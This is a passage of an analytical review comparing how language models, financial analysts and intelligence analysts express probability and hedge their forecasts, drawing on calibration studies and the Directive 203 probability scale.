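The confidence score also changed very little when accuracy changed a lot. Li and colleagues counted how many of the model's three chosen financial measures matched those that analysts forecast for the same company. The average error fell from 11.7% of the share price with no matches to 6.1% with three, but confidence rose by only about 0.045. At that rate, a one-point increase in average error, like the one after the cutoff, would lower the score by about 0.008, from roughly 0.69 to 0.68, which is too small a change for users to notice.

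GPT-4 Turbo gave higher confidence scores when it picked readable sentences or sentences with company guidance, and its forecasts tended to be more accurate in those cases. It also gave higher scores when it picked longer sentences, but sentence length was unrelated to accuracy.

Li and colleagues defined the score only as the model's level of certainty, so it is unclear what a score of 0.70 means. It cannot be the probability that the forecast is exactly right, because almost no earnings forecast is correct to the cent. If it were the probability of getting the direction right, the model would be overconfident by about 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues also do not report the average error at each level of confidence. A better prompt would ask for the probability that actual earnings fall within a set range of the forecast, such as 10%. Researchers could then compare that probability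 with how often earnings fall within the range.

The researchers repeated their main tests with GPT-4o and with a more professional prompt, and reached similar conclusions about what predicts accuracy. Models from 2026 may not produce such poor forecasts or such a flat score.

### How hedges can rise while the score does not

GPT-4o seemed to hedge more in market reports about later periods, while GPT-4 Turbo's confidence score stayed level. These results do not conflict, because the models and tasks were different. But a single model could also show both patterns, because hedges and confidence scores can refer to different things.

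Suppose a model writes a report on a company, gives its earnings forecast a score of 0.7, and spends two sentences explaining why last quarter's sales fell. If the quarter was before the model's training cutoff, the training data includes the reason, and the model states it without hedging. If the quarter was after the cutoff, the model writes that the fall "may reflect weaker demand" and was "possibly" due to a strike. The forecast may be no less certain in the second case, because the press release contains the sales figures either way. The model would then be correct to add the two hedges and leave the score at 0.7.

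The kind of question matters too. In their news test, Pęzik and colleagues told the models to write "I don't know" when they did not know an answer. GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, so its cutoff clearly affected its responses. But unlike the winner of last month's election, next year's earnings are unknown to everyone, so the model may treat a forecast made after its cutoff much like any other.

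A model might also give about the same number whatever the evidence. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence had a median of exactly 0.70 and an average close to that, so the model may have been giving a conventional figure for "fairly sure". Its hedges would not necessarily be as uniform, because the model chooses them sentence by sentence.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could have one model write a paragraph and give a score for each press release, then count hedges separately in sentences about the past and the future. If hedges increased only in sentences about the past, an unchanged score would be no cause for concern. If the model also hedged more about future earnings while its score stayed at 0.7, the hedging, the score, or both would be wrong.

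### Cutoff dates in before-and-after comparisons

Researchers making this kind of comparison need to know when the model's knowledge ended. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a published cutoff date doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, rather than to give researchers an exact boundary. The date may cover only the main body of training text, while the user feedback that developers collect later can contain newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, have released models without giving a date.

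Paleka and colleagues' main example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has an official training cutoff of October 2023. When asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, its answer was that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. Officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November. The researchers cannot confirm that the model was trained on later news, because in October the press was already discussing a visit and the date could have been a good guess.

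Wherever the answer came from, one sentence about the cutoff changed a denial into a confident statement, although the training data was the same. A model's caution about recent events may therefore depend partly on the cutoff date it has learned to report or is given in its instructions. That date can be wrong. In answer to Pęzik and colleagues, Grok-4 gave November 2023 as the end of its training data, but its developer, xAI, gives November 2024, and the news test supports xAI's date. If Grok-4 hedged according to the date it reports, it would start hedging about a year too early.

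An incorrect cutoff date usually makes a real change look smaller. If a model's confidence falls by 0.10 at its true cutoff, three months after the published one, a study with four quarters on each side would put one quarter from before the true cutoff in the "after" group and measure a fall of only 0.075. With an error of six months, it would measure 0.05. Such an error probably doesn't explain GPT-4 Turbo's flat result. Even if its published date were six months too early, the true fall would be at most about 0.02.

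Gradual or repeated losses of knowledge are harder to deal with. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for the largest of its Gemma 3 models. In the news test, the model's average score fell from 1.11 to 0.88 out of 2 in February 2023 and then to 0.13 in May 2024. If a study compared the year before August 2024 with the year after, the "before" year would include about three months with scores near zero, and scores for the rest of that year would be only moderate. The study would then underestimate any rise in hedging at the official cutoff, and some of the rise would seem to come too early for the cutoff to be the cause.

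Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the model's published cutoff date, or using only events from after its release. Even the release date is not completely safe if the developer later updates the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. Anthropic reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration in the instructions for its Claude chatbot, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

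### Analysts who use an AI tool

Analysts now also write with help from language models. In December 2023 the financial data company FactSet introduced Mercury, an assistant that answers questions using the company's databases and produces charts. Subscribers received it at no extra cost. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined how reports changed after the launch, using 46,853 pairs of reports and companies from January 2022 to October 2024.

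Because the researchers could not see who used Mercury, they compared reports that cited FactSet as a source with reports that did not, before and after the launch. This method counts an analyst who took one ordinary figure from FactSet as having access to the tool, and it may count one who drafted a whole report with ChatGPT as having none. The researchers argue that such mistakes should make the measured effects too small. They found no similar changes in reports that cited FactSet's competitors, which makes a general improvement in data services an unlikely explanation.

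After the launch, reports that cited FactSet became richer than the others, with 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more analytical methods. They also tended to appear sooner after earnings announcements. But their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. In other versions of the analysis, the loss was between about 0.10 and 0.20 standard deviations.

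The loss occurred mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Xue and colleagues also trained a statistical model on the information in the reports and found no comparable loss in its forecasts. They conclude that the tool gave busy analysts more material than they could check and combine.

The researchers measured repetition and readability in the reports, neither of which changed significantly, but they did not count hedges. They also looked for signs of machine-written prose. Sentences became slightly more uniform and an AI detector flagged more reports, but neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o mini, which extracted the information from each report, rated its own confidence that each item pointed to higher or lower earnings, so the ratings don't measure how sure the analyst sounded.

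Hedging would have been especially worth measuring here because the reports that cited FactSet also contained more conflicting signals after the launch, such as rising sales alongside shrinking margins. Careful analysts might have responded by hedging more, which would have warned readers about the less accurate forecasts. If the extra sources and charts instead led analysts to write with the same assurance or more, readers would have had less warning as the forecasts got worse.

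## Intelligence assessments: human standards and machine drafts

An official directive defines "likely" as a probability between 55% and 80% for US intelligence analysts, while stock analysts can use the word however they please. Intelligence services have been trying to make such words precise since the 1950s, and researchers have compared thousands of the services' forecasts that use them with what happened. There is much less evidence about assessments written by language models.

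### Kent's scale

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint view of the country's intelligence agencies, described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, had meant about 65%, but the official had understood a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

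Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent this by attaching odds to 11 common phrases. They soon decided that 11 grades were too fine for the evidence to support or the words to convey. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five grades between impossibility and certainty. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points.

Kent left "possible" off the scale, along with "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps". These words cover everything between impossible and certain, so Kent wanted analysts to save them for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. Readers could then treat "possible" as a warning to prepare, but they would stop noticing it if a report contained many trivial possibilities. Kent also banned modified forms such as "serious possibility" and "might well", which imply odds without stating them.

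Kent also accepted "we believe" as a synonym for "probably", so "we believe it is likely" could be read as two hedges. If each meant 75%, multiplying them would give 56%. Kent thought writers almost never intend this and that only "likely" should count. Researchers who count hedges with a word list would count two in this phrase, as they would in "could potentially".

Kent never got the scale adopted. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that it gave language a false precision, and Kent conceded that many readers would miss the intended meaning. But in a survey from the same period, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on the meaning of "likely" and "probable", though not of "possible".

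### Directive 203

The current US scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. The scale has seven grades of likelihood and two sets of terms for them. Later amendments concern training and complaints and do not change the scale.

| Kent's term | Probability | Directive 203's terms | Probability |
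|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| | | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
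| | | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

The two scales define some common words differently. An event with an 85% chance is "probable" on Kent's scale and "very likely" under the directive. Kent treated "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", but the directive puts it one grade lower. Kent's ranges also have gaps. No term covers a 15% chance, for example. Other organizations, including the UN's climate panel, use different ranges. A language model's training data probably contains text that follows several of these scales and much more that follows none, so a request to "use standard probability language" does not specify a scale.

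The directive requires analysts to use its terms whenever they express a likelihood, and "could" and "may" are not among those terms. It also bars analysts from avoiding difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, which rules out the safest hedge, saying that every outcome "could" happen.

Analysts may not follow the scale closely in practice. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the directive's framework. This is one person's recollection. The former analyst considers seven grades too many and proposes four, including "possible" for 30% to 50%, which is the kind of use Kent wanted to prevent.

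Fewer grades would be easier to use but would lose information. In a set of 764,448 geopolitical forecasts from a project that worked with the US intelligence agencies, rounding the numerical probabilities into broader categories made the forecasts systematically less accurate. Readers of a written report might not notice the loss, since they disagree so much about what the words mean.

### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

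Directive 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Here is an invented example:

- Country X will probably close its border this month. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on a single source whose earlier reports we could not check.

"Probably" means a chance of 55% to 80%, while "low confidence" describes the evidence behind that estimate. The directive forbids analysts from putting the two in the same sentence, as in "we have low confidence that Country X will probably close its border". A reader could easily merge them and conclude that the border will stay open.

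Two events can have the same likelihood but deserve different levels of confidence. A fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and more research will not change that. An analyst who knows almost nothing about two election candidates might also call the race roughly even, but a single good poll could move the estimate to 80%. Someone planning around the election would want to know how easily the estimate could change.

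Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences does not always work. "Country X will almost certainly close its border. We have low confidence in this judgement" follows the rule but makes little sense, because weak evidence can hardly justify a probability of 95%. The directive also does not define high, moderate and low confidence. In 2019, agencies were still using different criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most of their reports.

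GPT-4 Turbo's confidence scores for its earnings forecasts were similarly ambiguous because they could have referred either to the chance that a forecast was roughly right or to the quality of the press release.

### Turning words into numbers

Researchers need a number for a phrase like "a fair chance" before they can score it against the outcome. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) got these numbers from readers. They used 14 documents, mostly about Iran, Iraq, South Africa and Sudan. Nine came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and three from the defence publisher Jane's. The other two were declassified National Intelligence Estimates.

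The researchers listed 237 events that the documents forecast, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out forecasts that depended on another event. At least three readers per document, most of them with experience in intelligence or policy, then wrote down the probability that the text implied for each event, regardless of their own opinion. The researchers averaged these figures. Finally, people who had seen neither the documents nor the probabilities judged whether each event had happened.

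According to the 2007 estimate on Iraq, outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Two readers interpreted this as an 80% and an 85% chance that they would not be one, and a third gave no answer. One judge decided that outside actors had in fact been a major driver, while the other did not know, so the forecast counted as wrong, with an error of 0.83. The readers put the chance that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq at 30%, 50% and 70%, but the researchers did not score that forecast because the judges disagreed about the outcome. In total, they dropped 50 of the 237 events because the judges could not settle what had happened.

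For the remaining 187, the average error was 0.356, where 0 is perfect and someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.50. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do no better on events of this kind. If a forecaster gives every event a 75% chance and three quarters of them happen, the error is 0.25 three times out of four and 0.75 the fourth time, which averages 0.375. Most forecasts in these documents gave probabilities in this range, because their writers tended to cover uncertain events that they thought would probably happen.

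Calibration is a fairer test, and the documents did well on it. Observed frequencies differed from the inferred probabilities by 11 percentage points on average. Of the events that readers put at about 70%, 59% happened, compared with 85% of those at about 80% and 80% of those at about 90%. The documents could therefore help readers tell fairly likely events from very likely ones, but apparently not events at 80% from those at 90%.

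The results varied widely between documents. In the Iraq estimate, the average inferred probability was 62% for events that happened and 58% for those that did not, so the wording hardly distinguished between them. In a 2006 estimate on terrorism, the averages were 79% and 54%.

### Analysis reports and a prediction market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) applies a similar method to 41 US intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014 and compares them with a prediction market inside the intelligence community. The reports were well regarded and represented the joint view of experts from several agencies. In the market, participants use points instead of money to buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, and the price of a share serves as the group's probability of that outcome.

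Researchers drew 99 questions from the intelligence reports and posted them on a prediction market. Five experienced analysts read the reports and inferred a probability for each forecast. Because the analysts were busy, most questions had only two or three readers, and 16 had one. The average error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. The table below compares the probabilities with the outcomes.

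| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: came true | Market: questions | Market: came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Events that readers of the reports judged 60% to 80% likely happened only a third of the time, so the wording greatly overstated their chances. The market was not much more accurate in that range.

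The exact conditions in some of the questions may explain part of this, but they are probably not the main problem. The researchers replaced vague phrases with exact conditions in 71 questions. In their fictional example, a warning of "widespread fighting" becomes a question about a clash that kills at least 100 people within a week, with at least ten deaths on each side. A report could be right about the fighting and still fail that test. But the error was slightly higher on the other 28 questions, which kept the vague wording (0.427 compared with 0.412).

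The kind of event may matter more. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, compared with 115 of the 187 in the earlier study. Some of the earlier forecasts were that an existing situation would continue, such as Syria sheltering Iraqi exiles, and these often come true. Many questions in the later study seem to have been about something new. Answering 0% to all 99 questions would have given an average error of about 0.18, well below that of both the reports and the market. This is partly a weakness of the measure, which rewards extreme answers when most events do not happen, but it also shows how far both sources overestimated the chance of change.

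The market's access to later news does not seem to explain its lead. The researchers posted the questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but the lead was largest for the shortest delays and almost disappeared for delays of more than 50 days. When readers adjusted their figures for current events, the error fell only from 0.416 to 0.394.

### What readers add and lose

Nobody asked the analysts who wrote these reports what probabilities they had in mind. If an analyst meant 40% and readers understood 70%, the score counts the miscommunication as a bad forecast. That is reasonable for measuring what customers receive, but it cannot show whether the analysts' judgment or their wording was at fault.

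Averaging the inferred probabilities hides how much readers disagreed. The readers were professional analysts who read carefully and had the whole report, yet their inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers. If one reader infers 20% and another 80%, the average of 50% matches neither reading, and the wording has failed in the same way as "serious possibility" did in 1951.

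Readers may also mix their own opinions into the probabilities they infer from a report. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...*, reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between the probabilities readers inferred and the forecasts they had made themselves just before reading. The inferred probabilities had a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.252, compared with 0.194 for the readers' own forecasts and 0.188 for the market. Mandel concludes that the study really compared the market with five individual analysts, who forecast about as well as the market until they had to infer what a report meant.

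The correlation alone does not prove that readers' own forecasts influenced the probabilities they inferred, because informed readers and informed authors will often agree about which events are likely. Stastny and Lehner partly avoid this problem by testing whether a reader's own forecast and inferred probability fall on the same side of the average inferred probability for each question. The two were on the same side 61% of the time, where 50% would suggest no influence. Readers' opinions probably did affect the probabilities they inferred, but less than the correlation suggests. Either way, the gap between the reports and the market is weak evidence that the authors forecast badly.

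Canadian intelligence reports attached a number to each probability word, so research on them did not have to rely on readers' impressions. Examples in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, include "very unlikely" for one chance in ten and "almost certain" for nine in ten. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) assessed 1,514 forecasts and found very good calibration. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 contained probability words that could be converted into numbers. Calibration was again very good, but the analysts were underconfident, meaning their words were more cautious than their record justified.

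These analysts therefore erred in the opposite direction from the US reports in the market study. Their task may have been easier, since 96% of the forecasts in the 2014 study were for less than a year ahead, and most were for less than six months. The good result also covers only the forecasts with a probability word that the researchers could score. The other 1,609, or 44% of the larger collection, had no such word.

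Nobody knows how typical these results are. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. Only a handful of human baselines exist for judging whether a language model words its assessments better or worse than human analysts, and these baselines differ.

### Gemini and Copilot on the official rating scale

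ODNI has a rating scale for grading analytic writing against the standards in Directive 203. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (*International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence*), John Borek and Seth Marcotte used it to grade output from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot and compared the results with those of human analysts.

A summary in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) lists the models' three main weaknesses as describing the quality and credibility of sources, expressing uncertainty, and distinguishing facts from assumptions and judgements. The models received their highest ratings for considering alternatives, for relevance to the reader, and for clear and logical argument. The summary contains no scores, model versions or description of the tasks, so it doesn't show how far the models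 were from the human analysts or whether newer versions would do better.

A low rating for uncertainty does not necessarily mean that the models used too few hedges, or too many. ODNI asks for much more than the right probability word. Analysts should explain what the uncertainty comes from, how it affects the conclusion and, where appropriate, what new information would change it. Compare two invented drafts:

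- Country X will probably devalue its currency this year.
- Country X will probably devalue its currency this year, because its reserves cover only two months of imports. Our figure for the reserves is six months old, and a new foreign loan would make devaluation unlikely.

Both drafts use "probably" correctly, but only the second comes close to the standard. An automated count of hedges would show little difference between them, apart from the extra "unlikely".

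To avoid all three weaknesses, a writer must keep track of where each statement came from and how well the evidence supports it. A model that condenses several reports into one paragraph can easily lose this information, even if every sentence is accurate. It may then present a claim from a reliable intercept and one from a doubtful informant in the same tone. This is a plausible explanation for the weaknesses, but testing it would require the drafts and their source material.

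Ratings of this kind are also unreliable when only one person gives them. In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters used a rubric based on Directive 203 to assess 64 analytical reports on hypothetical problems. Their individual ratings were unreliable despite the training, but averages across several raters were much more consistent. The researchers recommend at least three raters per report. A small difference in scores between Gemini and a human analyst would mean little if only one or two people had done the grading.

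In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that a model's summaries meet the directive. The difficulties it lists include invented sources and different outputs from the same input. Because outputs vary, a grade for one draft is weak evidence about the next, and a fair test would have to grade several drafts of each assessment.

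### An authoritative tone

One opinion within the US intelligence profession in 2026 is that analysts may give generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. On this view, confident language and orderly arguments can create an illusion of understanding for both the analyst who uses the draft and colleagues who read the result. This is a professional judgement rather than an experimental finding. One proposed remedy is to label the parts of an assessment that a model wrote and record the prompts.

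A draft that argues clearly but handles uncertainty badly may be riskier than one that does both badly, because readers have more reason to believe it and no better way of telling which parts are weak. The ratings for Gemini and Copilot give some reason to take this risk seriously. Adding hedges would help only if they showed the analyst which paragraphs to check.

Readers of human reports can sometimes tell from the reasoning that a conclusion is weak. Stastny and Lehner recorded 37 cases in which readers moved their own forecasts away from the forecast the report implied. One reader started at 60%, took the report to imply 75% and then went down to 25%. The new forecast was more accurate in 32 of the 37 cases. When readers moved towards the report's conclusion, their forecasts improved in 72 cases and got worse in 81. The number of reversals is small, but they suggest that the analysis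 in these reports contained useful information that the reports' forecasts did not reflect.

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers can do the same with machine drafts. Whether they can would depend on whether the reasoning in a draft reflects the evidence or merely supports the conclusion. Researchers could test this by having a model and a human analyst write drafts from the same source material, on events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and collecting readers' forecasts before and after they read each draft.

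The same experiment could measure verbal calibration with the method of Lehner and colleagues. Researchers could also ask the model for a probability for each event, as they could have asked the human authors. If the model gave 40% and readers of its draft inferred 70%, the wording would be misleading whatever the outcome. If both figures were 70% and such events happened a third of the time, the problem would be the forecast, and choosing different probability words would not fix it.

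## Essays and advice: who hedges more

Researchers have compared how often people and models hedge on matched tasks, including student essays and quiz advice. These are not forecasts, but nobody seems to have made the same comparison for market outlooks or intelligence assessments. Two of the comparisons suggest that models hedge less than people. Another, with newer models, suggests that they express caution about as often as experts do, but in emptier phrases that do not identify what is uncertain.

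### Student essays

*Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) found that argumentative essays by ChatGPT contained significantly fewer hedges and boosters than essays by British students. A companion paper, *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026), gives detailed counts for 145 essays by GPT-4 and 145 by British students, on topics such as fox hunting, the lottery and Britain's relationship with the EU. The researchers searched for the items on Hyland's list and read every match in context, so they did not count "may" when it gave permission.

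GPT-4 used about a third as many hedges as the students (7.5 against 21.3 per 1,000 words) and about a third as many boosters (3.1 against 9.9), so its prose was flatter, with fewer signs of doubt or conviction.

Readers may still take a statement without hedges as a sign of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with the beginning of a model's answer and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when it began with a booster, such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it was a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

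The word "would" accounts for more than half of the gap in hedges between GPT-4 and the students, making up 36% of the students' hedges and only 3% of GPT-4's. It may not always express doubt. When one student argued that many people would lose their jobs if boxing were banned, "would" may only have marked the case as hypothetical. With "would" excluded, the students still hedged almost twice as often as GPT-4, at 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 7.2.

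The gap is wider for words that express how likely something is, which matter in a forecast. The students used "probably", "perhaps", "likely" and "possible" about four times as often as GPT-4, which wrote "probably" only once in 145 essays. GPT-4's most common hedge was "often", which it used more than the students did. "Interest rates often fall in a recession" is a cautious generalization, but it does not give the probability that they will fall in the next one.

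The prompts may explain part of the difference. Jiang and Hyland gave GPT-4 the role of an expert in academic writing and asked for a "persuasive writing style", which could discourage hedging. They also requested many essays at once (16 on transport, for example). Essays written together may resemble one another, so the 145 texts probably contain less information than 145 independent ones.

The students are also a questionable standard. Their hedge rate is well above the 14.6 per 1,000 words that Hyland found in research articles, and Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperienced writers may overload their essays with hedges.

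### Advice in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired people taking a ten-question quiz with an adviser who chatted with them about each question. The adviser was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for steering the quiz taker to an assigned answer. The assigned answer was wrong for about half of the questions. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 as the adviser.

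The human advisers used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the models, relative to the length of their messages. But Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human advisers, so someone who chatted with Claude saw three to four times as many hedges in total as someone who chatted with a human adviser.

The models also used more "maximizers", extreme boosters such as "completely" and "totally". The counts probably understate how sure the models sounded, because neither the booster list nor the maximizer list includes "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the paper's sample chats. The lists have other faults too. "Largely" is listed as both a hedge and a booster, and the booster list includes "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses.

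Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the human advisers' advice 59.9%. Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's lead to its use of maximizers, but they found no sign that hedging less often made it more persuasive.

The experiment is weak evidence of how models express real uncertainty. The prompt gave them the correct answer to each trivia question and told them to be concise and never add disclaimers. A model given the answer has no uncertainty to express, and if it must argue for a wrong answer, hedging would weaken its argument. The quiz in the Claude experiment also included forecasting questions, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a given day. Hedge rates for those questions alone would be more relevant to forward-looking reports, but the paper's counts combine all the question types.

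### Evidence and the appearance of caution

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) examines whether writers who express caution connect it to any evidence. The study covers 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by experts, non-experts and language models. The expert texts come from outlets such as *Aeon*, *The New Yorker* and the Cato Institute, and the non-expert texts from Medium and *Real Life* magazine. The human texts all predate November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the model texts in answer to questions based on the experts' topics.

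Bakhshi divides expressions of certainty and doubt into two categories:

- "Genuine" markers tie a claim to evidence or give it a particular strength. They include "may" and "probably", verbs such as "suggests", and phrases such as "judging by the biopsy results".
- "Performed" markers sound cautious but do not say what is uncertain or why. One kind calls a subject "deeply nuanced". Another says that "it depends on how one defines causation" and leaves it there.

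The labels "genuine" and "performed" are stronger than their definitions justify. "Prices may fall" counts as containing a genuine marker even though it cites no evidence. The genuine category also includes boosters such as "must" and "clearly", so the density of genuine markers is not a hedge rate. Each sentence is labelled separately, so "it depends on how one defines causation" may count as performed even if the next sentence gives the definition.

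The table shows the average number of markers per sentence. The last three columns are calculated from these averages, and the final one matches the ratio the paper reports.

| Group | Genuine | Performed | Performed as a share of both | Genuine divided by performed | The paper's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 17% | 5.0 | 0.267 |
| Models | 0.242 | 0.114 | 32% | 2.1 | 0.217 |
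| Human non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 | 24% | 3.1 | 0.172 |

Performed markers appeared twice as often in the models' texts as in those of either human group. Eighteen of the models' 75 texts ended in unresolved uncertainty, compared with six by non-experts and two by experts.

The paper's ratio is easy to misread. Bakhshi divides the density of genuine markers by the density of performed markers plus one, and states that a result above 1 means genuine markers outweigh performed ones. The experts' ratio is 0.283 / 1.057, or 0.267, which by this rule would mean they used mostly performed markers, although they used five times as many genuine markers as performed ones.

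The added 1 avoids division by zero in texts with no performed markers, but it is far larger than the densities. The divisor is therefore always close to 1, and the ratio is nearly equal to the genuine density. A text with a genuine marker in nine sentences out of ten and no performed markers would still score only 0.9. The formula also affects the ranking, since the paper's ratio puts the models between the two human groups and plain division puts them last.

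### How far to trust the comparison

The prompt told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human writers presumably had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the instruction about uncertainty increased the models' genuine markers and reduced their performed ones, but it could easily have increased both, because a model that has to show uncertainty about free will can write that the answer depends on the definition.

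The averages give some support to this suspicion. They imply that phrases about definitions and perspectives appeared less than once in a typical expert text but four or five times in a typical model text. The relative difference was much smaller for phrases about complexity, which averaged 4.6 per expert text and 7.3 per model text.

Instructions can greatly change such counts. Zhou and colleagues gave exam questions to nine models from 2023 or earlier. With a standard prompt, 6% of the answers contained an expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, 71% did.

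Another weakness is that a language model assigned the labels, and Bakhshi did not formally check them against human coders. Deciding whether a phrase is empty takes more judgement than finding a hedge, and GPT-4o produced many false alarms even at finding hedges when Paige and colleagues tested it. If the labelling model was more likely to label typical chatbot phrases as empty than equally empty phrases by a magazine writer, it would have exaggerated the difference.

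The experts used 17% more genuine markers per sentence than the models, but this lead could disappear or reverse if markers were counted per word, because the experts' sentences were probably longer. The texts total about 600,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the models kept to the 1,500 words that the prompt requested, their sentences averaged about 14 words, or fewer than 20 tokens, which means the human sentences averaged roughly 30 tokens. Counting per word would also increase the models' excess of performed markers.

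Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models on the paper's composite scores and concluded that the pattern holds for language models in general. But the groups were small, with 31 texts by GPT-5.1, 19 by DeepSeek, 13 by Claude and 12 by Gemini. Comparing 12 texts with 13 would, more than half the time, miss a difference in performed markers as large as the one between models and experts. Models did seem to differ in the J.P. Morgan market reports, where GPT-4o's hedging rose and Gemini's did not, so they may not all hedge alike.

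### Fewer hedges and emptier ones

Models can hedge less than people and also hedge more emptily, because the studies counted different expressions. Jiang and Hyland and Liu and colleagues both used versions of Hyland's list, which consists mostly of single words such as "may" and "probably". The list includes a few phrases that could count as performed, such as "from this perspective", but it misses "deeply nuanced" and "admits no easy answers". Here are two invented forecasts:

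- Interest rates will probably fall this year, because inflation has been lower than expected since March.
- The outlook for interest rates is complex and depends on one's perspective, but they will fall this year.

A program using Hyland's list would find one hedge in the first forecast and none in the second. Bakhshi's method would find "probably" in the first and two performed phrases in the second. If a person wrote like the first forecast and a model like the second, the model would hedge less by Hyland's list and more by Bakhshi's method. The model's forecast would also be less useful, because it would contain a warning about uncertainty and then a flat prediction, with no indication of how likely a fall is.

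The total amount of caution may hardly differ between experts and models. Across both categories, the experts averaged 0.34 markers per sentence and the models 0.36. The mix of categories differed more, as almost a third of the models' markers were performed, compared with a sixth of the experts'.

Whether models hedge more than people also depends on which people are studied. The models in Bakhshi's study used fewer genuine markers per sentence than experts but more than non-experts.

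The instructions may also explain the results. GPT-4 was told to write persuasively, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were told to avoid disclaimers, and all three hedged less than people. The four models that were told to engage with uncertainty used plenty of cautious phrases. Testing how models hedge by default would require giving the same models the same topics with a neutral prompt, and ideally with each of these instructions in turn.

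### What models learn from the training text

Jiang and Hyland attribute GPT-4's sparse hedging to its training data and its word-by-word prediction. Word prediction alone cannot explain the result, because a model that predicted the students' essays perfectly would hedge as much as the students did. The explanation has to involve the kind of text the model imitates.

Hyland's counts imply roughly 5 hedges per 1,000 words in textbooks, and GPT-4's rate of 7.5 is closer to that than to the rate in research articles. When asked for an essay by an "expert in academic writing", GPT-4 may therefore have written something like textbook prose.

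Ulmer and colleagues counted uncertainty markers in news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books, and found that their frequency depended strongly on genre. Hedging also varies between research fields. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), almost all articles in most fields contain hedges, but the share is lower in an electronics journal and a journal on fractals. A language model judged the articles in that study, but Hyland's counts also differed widely between disciplines.

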